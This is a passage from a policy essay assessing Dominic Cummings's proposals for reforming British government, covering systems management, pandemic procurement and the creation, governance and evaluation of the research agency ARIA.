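Sam Freedman, who worked with Cummings at the Department for Education, takes his objection to the military and single-party examples further in *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state*. He points out that they include no major social reform, and that the politicians in them did little more than approve funding. There is no test of a good school that everyone would accept, as there was for sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home. For a decade, Freedman writes, the department argued that academies, state schools free of local council control, did better without the national curriculum. It also wrote a primary curriculum so detailed that it required children to learn about fronted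 adverbials. Configuration management would have exposed this contradiction but could not have resolved it, because two ministers disagreed about autonomy.

Freedman also gives a political reason why the system survives. Cummings treats ministers' short careers as an obstacle to reform, while Freedman thinks they make ministers prefer things as they are. A minister usually has about two years in a post, and only one in ten of the junior ministers appointed in 2010 lasted until the end of that Parliament. Such a minister wants announcements and gains little from careful work whose results will arrive under a successor. Freedman says nobody ran a randomised trial of any policy he or Cummings worked on at the department, because ministers introduced each one nationwide at once. He would start by binding ministers to a rule that every policy except an emergency measure needs a pilot and an independent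 evaluation, which is very different from Schriever's single approval. Apollo needed patient politicians too, and Lambright, in *Managing America to the Moon*, considers it remarkable that support for the programme lasted long enough to reach the goal.

In the 1960s, President Lyndon Johnson's administration extended a Pentagon planning and budgeting system to its anti-poverty programmes, according to *Systems management and the War on Poverty*, an essay that draws on research by David Jardini. Local Community Action Programs had invited poor residents to protest against plans or propose changes to them. The administration wanted less protest and more control, and the Pentagon's system let central analysts manage the programmes. The system was poorly suited to this work because the people affected had their own views about what the programmes should do, and a policy imposed from Washington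 lost the local support it needed.

Cummings could fairly reply that this was the method of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, whom he blames for wrecking what Schriever and Mueller had built. But McNamara's method is harder to separate from theirs than Cummings suggests. Schriever's procedures were designed to free one project from headquarters, and within a decade headquarters was using them to run everything. Hallion writes that McNamara took them over and used them to centralise control.

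Post #31 contains a similar warning from China, where systems engineering has been highly prestigious since the missile scientist Qian Xuesen brought it home from California. Cummings quotes a Chinese researcher who said that hard systems engineering worked well for rockets "but not for more complex social problems", so the researcher and a colleague added the study of social relationships to their models.

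The most useful defence of Cummings comes from writers who distrust systems analysis. Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* (2025) argues that planners can't redesign a health service or an economy as if it were a circuit, because people resist and adapt. On this view, Schriever succeeded because he stopped trying to fix the old approval system and started a small new one beside it. Estonia did something similar with a civilian service, introducing electronic identity cards in the early 2000s for signing documents and filing taxes, then extending them to voting in 2005 and prescriptions in 2010. If this is right, a government should start with a small new system, as Schriever did, rather than plan a whole welfare system in advance.

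### Buying in a hurry

Cummings puts British spending on procurement and contracting at about £250 billion a year. He says the rules favour large, well-connected companies, because small ones can't pay for the lawyers or wait out the delays. He also claims he could find savings of £350 million a week within days. That is about £18 billion a year, or 7% of the total. The figure is not absurd, but he gives no breakdown.

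At a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing in March 2021, the MP Carol Monaghan asked Cummings how he would stop "extreme freedom" from becoming "extreme cronyism". He cited the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, he said, handed out about 2% of American GDP, often on a handshake, and Congress was later astonished to find no corruption. (In post #31 Cummings had used a figure of about 1%.) He blamed the Pentagon's elaborate rules of the 1960s for the cronyism in the defence industry since then.

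Complicated rules can protect the firms that know how to work them, but the Manhattan Project is little evidence about what happens when governments relax the rules more widely. It was one honest case, run in secret during a world war. Monaghan objected that the bomb was a specific target, and Cummings replied that ARPA's computing research had been just as honest without one. Even Schriever looked at the Manhattan Project's organisation and rejected it, because missiles were more complicated than the bomb.

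The pandemic was a better test, with two very different results. Cummings told the committee that the health department's buying had been a "total disaster" and that the government had therefore taken vaccines away from it. The Vaccine Taskforce, under the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, ordered several kinds of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to start vaccinating the public with a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six candidates across three technologies and, according to Works in Progress, committed $12.5 billion through agreements that avoided the standard procurement rules. Backing several candidates at once was another use of concurrency. If each candidate had a 30% chance and their failures were unrelated, the chance of getting at least one vaccine from six would have been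 88%. The money spent on failed candidates was small compared with the damage a longer pandemic would have done.

Officials buying masks and gowns also set aside normal competition, and they created a priority lane for suppliers that ministers, MPs and senior officials recommended. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in November 2020 that about one in ten suppliers in that lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. The auditors found no evidence that ministers took part in the buying decisions, but they found that officials had often failed to record why they chose a supplier or how they dealt with possible conflicts of interest. Without those records, honest officials could not prove they had been fair.

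Both teams worked outside the usual rules, so speed alone can't explain the difference. The Taskforce dealt with a limited number of developers, had people who could judge the science, and bought products that still had to pass clinical trials and satisfy a regulator. The equipment buyers faced thousands of offers, many from companies they had never heard of. Freedman believes Cummings acted in good faith in trying to buy protective equipment faster, but says the rules exist to stop people who act in bad faith.

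The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, was meant to address both concerns. It replaced regulations based on EU law and lets public bodies design their own competitions instead of using a fixed set of procedures. Ministers can allow contracts without competition when this is necessary to protect life, and buyers must normally publish a notice before they award a contract directly. The emergency power resembles what Cummings asked for in 2021, when he told the committee that some part of the state must be able to buy "at speed and scale". The evidence linking him to the Act is circumstantial, however. The Cabinet Office published its proposals in December 2020, a month after he left Downing Street, and Brexit had given any government a reason to rewrite the rules. The Act also does not address one of his main complaints, made in post #31, that most of the officials in charge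 of multibillion-pound purchases were mediocre. It does not determine who gets those jobs or how long they stay.

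## ARPA and PARC as models, and the creation of ARIA

For scientific research, Cummings wanted not only faster procurement but also a funder that worked outside the normal rules from the start. He based the idea on ARPA's computing office and PARC. His 2018 post on the subject came with a 47-page essay. According to The Conversation, he was most interested in the years from 1962 to 1975.

### What Cummings took from ARPA and PARC

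Cummings summarised his principles for MPs on 17 March 2021, in evidence published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *A new UK research funding agency* (2021). He said that the director of a research agency needs good taste in ideas and people, and that individuals must be able to back a project without a committee. Committees look for agreement, so an odd idea that one member loves usually loses to a safe one that everyone can accept. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who advised Boris Johnson and helped design ARIA, gives the favourite example in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*: ARPA's director approved about $1 million for the ARPANET after a 20-minute conversation.

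Nobody can write good taste into a rule, so much depends on each good funder finding the next one. According to Cummings, Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, found Licklider, who found Robert Taylor, who went on to PARC. A memo from Alan Kay's research institute, VPRI (2004), lists four heads of ARPA's computing office between 1962 and 1972, so each served only two or three years. British ministers last about as long, and Cummings treats their turnover as a cause of failure. Turnover probably did less harm at ARPA because each new head shared the last one's aims.

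Cummings also wanted researchers to have time to find the right problem. Kay writes that the funders of the 1960s agreed with researchers on a desirable future without specifying the goals or how to reach them. In Licklider's version of that future, computers would become "interactive intellectual amplifiers for all humans". Applicants for an ordinary grant have to state what they will have produced by the third year. Researchers with only Licklider's description to work from could not have done this honestly, because they first had to work out what to build.

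Once such a person had a plan, Cummings wanted ARIA to be able to offer perhaps £50 million a year for ten years. He said British funders support individuals who write papers, but they are terrible at supporting teams that make software or tools. Demis Hassabis had to go to California for the money to start DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought.

Cummings expected most of ARIA's projects to fail. He suggested that a third might work, then said the real figure would probably be lower. People who had worked at similar organisations told him that "if it is not failing, then it is failing". He also borrowed Kay's comparison with baseball, where a player who gets a hit three times in ten is excellent.

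Finally, he wanted the agency to be free of Treasury approvals, civil service pay scales and the rest of Whitehall's controls. When he arrived in 2019, applicants for pure mathematics grants had to fill in a form assessing their work's likely impact, although Alan Turing, for example, could not have predicted in 1936 that his paper on computation would lead to digital computers. He said it took him 18 months to get rid of the form, which came back twice after officials had told him it was gone.

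Cummings showed the MPs a chart by Michael Nielsen, whose ideas on tools for thought he also used. The chart shows the possible ways of funding science as a large space, with almost every existing funder inside one small red area. These funders ask panels of established scientists to judge applications, and they count the papers that result. A funder could instead let one person decide, pay a team for a decade or accept a piece of software as the result. Cummings said there was no point in creating ARIA if it ended up in the red area too.

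The chart is a good argument for variety, but it gives no reason to think that the untried designs are better. Some may be untried because they wouldn't work. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *UK ARPA*, asks whether a British ARPA could serve as an experiment in science policy alongside UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, which was then spending £7 billion a year. Treating it as an experiment seems right, though one new agency tests only one more of a very large number of possible designs.

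### Why ARPA rather than DARPA

Cummings associated the later DARPA with missions with a fixed goal and a deadline, like Apollo. He thought Licklider's vaguer vision had been more powerful because it gave researchers decades of work. In his account, the agency became more bureaucratic in 1975 and then had to invent official reasons for funding things like the internet.

*Easter Message* (Licklider, 1975), written that April, supports the date. It warned fellow researchers that ARPA's leaders were devaluing basic research in favour of quick answers to the Defense Department's current problems. ARPA's informal way of funding research lasted longer. In the 1960s and 1970s, an ARPA manager could ring a researcher and ask if he or she wanted to do a project. The Good Science Project quotes two historians who found that changes to contracting law transformed this style of funding in the 1980s.

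The agency was evidently still productive after the change that Cummings regrets. In his blog post *On the referendum #31*, he credits the DARPA of the 1970s with stealth aircraft, satellite positioning and precision weapons, and dates one of the main weapons concepts to about 1978. The National Science Foundation, a more conventional body, also did much of the later work on the internet. It paid for a network for computer science departments without defence contracts and, from 1986, for the backbone that turned a research network into public infrastructure. ARPA's freedom probably mattered most at the beginning, when few people saw the point of connecting computers. Cummings told the MPs that ARIA should be able to fund both visions and missions.

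### From a promise to an agency

Johnson visited Cummings at home on the Sunday before becoming prime minister in July 2019. Cummings asked him to double the science budget, create an ARPA-like body, be "deadly serious" about leaving the European Union and support changes to how Whitehall works. According to Cummings, Johnson said "Deal".

Cummings told the MPs that the agency was not his idea and that scientists had been recommending something like it for decades. Phillips agrees, and says that several government teams had already tried to set one up. Cummings and his colleagues added political backing. The Queen's Speech of October 2019 included the agency, and the Conservative manifesto for that December's election promised £800 million for high-risk, high-reward research. When officials objected that part of the plan was risky, Phillips could reply that the manifesto had promised high-risk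 research.

Creating the agency was still slow. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, said it seemed to have "the gestation period of an elephant". Brexit took up most of late 2019, and the pandemic interrupted the work in 2020. That autumn, after a year of discussion, the Treasury argued that the agency did not need its own law. Cummings said officials there were afraid that every other public body would want the same freedom. Cummings had left government by the time the bill was published in March 2021.

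Parliament passed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act in 2022, and ARIA formally began work on 26 January 2023. Its first eight programme directors, who choose and manage the research, joined that October, four years after the Queen's Speech. In contrast, the United States founded ARPA within a year of the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. The MP Aaron Bell asked whether such a body could succeed without the fear created by a war or an event like Sputnik, and Cummings answered that the pandemic ought to be frightening enough.

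| | What Cummings asked for | What the Act provides | How ARIA works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | A director and at most four trustees | A chair, executives and outside members, including the government's chief scientific adviser | Eleven seats |
| Ministers' powers | No part in spending decisions | Ministers appoint the chair and outside members, and can give orders on national security | ARIA picks its own programmes |
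| Mission | Faster discovery, and an advantage for Britain in some fields | No single mission, but a duty to consider growth, innovation and quality of life | Work ranges from crops to brain implants |
| Procurement | Freedom from the normal rules | Exemption | ARIA funds universities, companies and investors |
| Freedom of information | Exemption | Exemption | Quarterly disclosures, and replies to requests for environmental information |
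| Protection from closure | Freedom to back people for ten years | Ministers need a new law to close it in its first ten years | It has outlived its sponsoring department |

Cummings complained to the MPs that the bill contained too many restrictions, but he got most of what he wanted. A new public body normally needs a business case that sets out in detail, years ahead, what it will do. Phillips says ARIA's is essentially empty, because its designers wanted to hire good leaders first and let them decide the rest. The main departure from Cummings's plan is the board, which is more than twice the size he had in mind. He wanted a handful of trustees because he thought nobody on a large board takes real responsibility.

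### Customers and industry

Critics point out that DARPA has a customer in the armed forces, which can buy the useful weapons it produces, while ARIA has no equivalent buyer. A witness told the UK Parliament that American public research spending, then about $200 billion a year, overwhelmingly serves specific public missions. Roughly half of it paid for developing products that only the government needs, many of them military.

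Bell suggested the health department or the National Health Service (NHS) for the role. Cummings disagreed because he wanted ARIA to look across all of science, and he thought departments should have their own small, long-term research funds. The Labour Party wanted Parliament to give ARIA a mission. Phillips replied that no one in Washington in the late 1950s would have told ARPA to create the personal computer industry. He said that if ministers already knew what the mission should be, they could give it to UKRI.

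That is a strong answer on how to choose research, but it barely addresses who will use the results. The ARPANET's first users were researchers whom ARPA already funded, so adoption was easy. A medical device needs hospitals to buy it. ARIA has funded an NHS trial of an implant that sends ultrasound into the brains of people with psychiatric or neurological disorders, which at least involves a possible customer early. If the trial succeeded, the NHS would still have to decide whether to pay for the device.

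Another objection is that Britain lacks the industry that surrounds DARPA. In *The problem Dominic Cummings’s ARPA won’t solve*, the economics writer David Adler suggests that Britain may already be the most inventive country in the world, citing the first commercial jet and the research behind lithium-ion batteries. On that view, the country does not need more inventions. The government accepted part of this argument in a reply to MPs in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026). It acknowledged that Britain's strength in early-stage innovation is not always sustained and that growing companies struggle to find British capital.

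The Guardian reported in May 2026 that ARIA had awarded £23 million to nine American technology companies and £29.4 million to three American venture capital groups. Two recipients had registered with Companies House, the British company register, days before they received more than £10 million each. The economist Cecilia Rikap accused ARIA of using public money to make the American technology industry more powerful.

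Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, defended the agency's US partnerships before a House of Lords committee on 8 September. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, had asked why most of its "activation partners", the outside organisations it works with, were American. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), Fisher said the benefits outweighed the risks and that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility". Two weeks later, ARIA's *Building on what works and going further* (2026) announced five more partners.

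The sums in the Guardian's report come to about £52 million, or 6.5% of the original £800 million. Fisher is right that an agency looking for the best people should not turn them away for being American, and the implant in the NHS trial comes from an American organisation. But Cummings wanted ARIA to win an advantage for Britain. It would help if ARIA published how many people each foreign recipient employs in Britain and who will own the resulting patents.

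### Private research

Terence Kealey, a biochemist who opposes most public funding of science, thinks a British ARPA is a mistake. He argues that good researchers are limited in number, so those the government employs are unavailable to the private sector. He credits America's success in computing to PARC, a private laboratory, rather than ARPA. When the government announced ARIA, Kealey (2021) predicted in *History suggests the ‘British ARPA’ will be a wasteful failure* that it would waste its £800 million.

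The dates don't fit Kealey's account very well. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) dates the first signal on the network to 29 October 1969, before PARC existed. Kealey's own history of the move from ARPA to PARC also suggests that public money helped train the researchers a private company later employed, which is close to the opposite of crowding out.

Companies might not fund this kind of work if governments stopped. Matt Clifford, who later became ARIA's first chair, discussed plans for a private ARPA in his newsletter. He noted that most of the celebrated corporate laboratories belonged to cash-rich monopolies, and concluded that governments were still the most likely funders.

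Kealey's point about scarce researchers is stronger in some fields than in others. One ARIA programme aims to make computing for AI a thousand times cheaper, so it competes for engineers with some of the richest companies. Another is trying to build synthetic chloroplasts for potatoes, a field where fewer companies are hiring. At its present size, ARIA can't harm the private sector much. The concern would be more serious if its budget grew to the £3 billion to £5 billion a year that Cummings told the MPs he could imagine.

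### Trust and favouritism

The MP Katherine Fletcher asked Cummings how five people would stop the "tinfoil hat brigade" from talking them out of a hundred million pounds. He said the government would have to pick the five very carefully. Veterans of ARPA had told him that great funders seemed to be rarer than Nobel prize winners, and he called this the most obvious way for ARIA to fail. His answer was candid but worrying, because an agency that needs such rare people may do badly once more ordinary ones take over. Kay's institute, which admired ARPA more than almost anyone, admitted that ARPA's key principles had "proven elusive".

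ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law makes favouritism harder to detect, and Labour tried and failed to remove it. The agency publishes quarterly disclosures and its replies to requests for environmental information, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025). A Lords committee questioned its leaders in November 2024, but the Commons science committee first did so in September 2025, more than two and a half years after the agency began work. ARIA's freedom from civil service pay scales has also been expensive. Spencer (2025), in *We can still make history*, put the pay, bonus and pension of Ilan Gur, the first chief executive, at £455,000.

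ARIA's most disputed programme, worth about £50 million, includes small outdoor experiments on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. Some scientists warned that such methods could disrupt rainfall. Thomas (2026) wrote a hostile report on the agency for ETC Group, an environmental campaign organisation. The programme is arguably the sort of research Parliament created ARIA to fund, since a more cautious funder might have avoided the subject. But Cummings's argument for letting one person place a bet is weaker when failure could harm people who had no say than when the funder loses only money.

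A different problem arose in 2026, when Clifford took a job at the American AI company Anthropic while still ARIA's chair. The science minister, McDonald (2026), explained the sequence in a letter to MPs. Officials learned of the plan on 31 July and decided that the conflict was manageable if Clifford stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The news became public on 2 September. Two days later the chair of the Commons science committee called it "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work, and agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor.

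Nobody has shown that Anthropic gained anything, and ARIA's chair was subject to the same code of conduct as the board members of other public bodies. Still, the arrangement ended four days after outsiders learned of it, though officials had been content with it for a month, and this is a better argument for openness than any general argument about public money.

### How to judge ARIA

In 2024–25 ARIA had 53 employees and a budget of £276 million. In the 2025 spending review, the government promised it at least £1 billion up to 2029, or about £250 million a year. Phillips had expected £400 million a year, which he said was roughly the budget of a single DARPA office, and he thought even that was too little for such a broad remit. He feared that in ten years nobody would know whether the idea was wrong or ARIA had made too few bets.

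An excellent agency of ARIA's size could easily have no great success to report, and a poor one could have one by luck. ARIA recruited eight programme directors in 2023 and eight more in 2025. If each runs one programme, and each programme has an independent 5% chance of a result as important as the ARPANET, the probability that all sixteen fail to produce one is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. With twice as many programmes, it would fall to 19%.

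Cummings's view that failure is healthy makes this harder, since it lets ARIA's supporters count almost any outcome in its favour. Forecasting, which he also champions, could help. Each programme director could record at the start how likely the programme is to reach each of its main goals, and ARIA could publish these estimates when the programme ends. If about a tenth of the goals that directors rated at 10% succeeded, the failures would be an expected result of taking risks. If directors rated many goals at 50% and hardly any succeeded, they would lack the judgement that the model depends on.

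Other evidence should arrive before the end of the decade. It would count in ARIA's favour if many of its teams had earlier failed to get money from UKRI, and if other laboratories were using the tools they made. Outsiders can measure the computing programme against its target if they allow for computing getting cheaper every year anyway. It would count against the model if ARIA mostly funded people UKRI already supported, or if nearly all its projects succeeded, because that would mean it was choosing safe ones.

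Fisher replaced Gur at ARIA in February 2026, and the government disbanded the agency's sponsoring department that summer (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Clifford has also left, so the next few years will show whether the agency can keep its freedom without its first leaders. In the early 2030s ministers will gain the power to close ARIA without a new law. Phillips wants former DARPA directors and leading technologists to inspect it before ministers decide, because he expects management consultants to look for tidy processes instead of good people.
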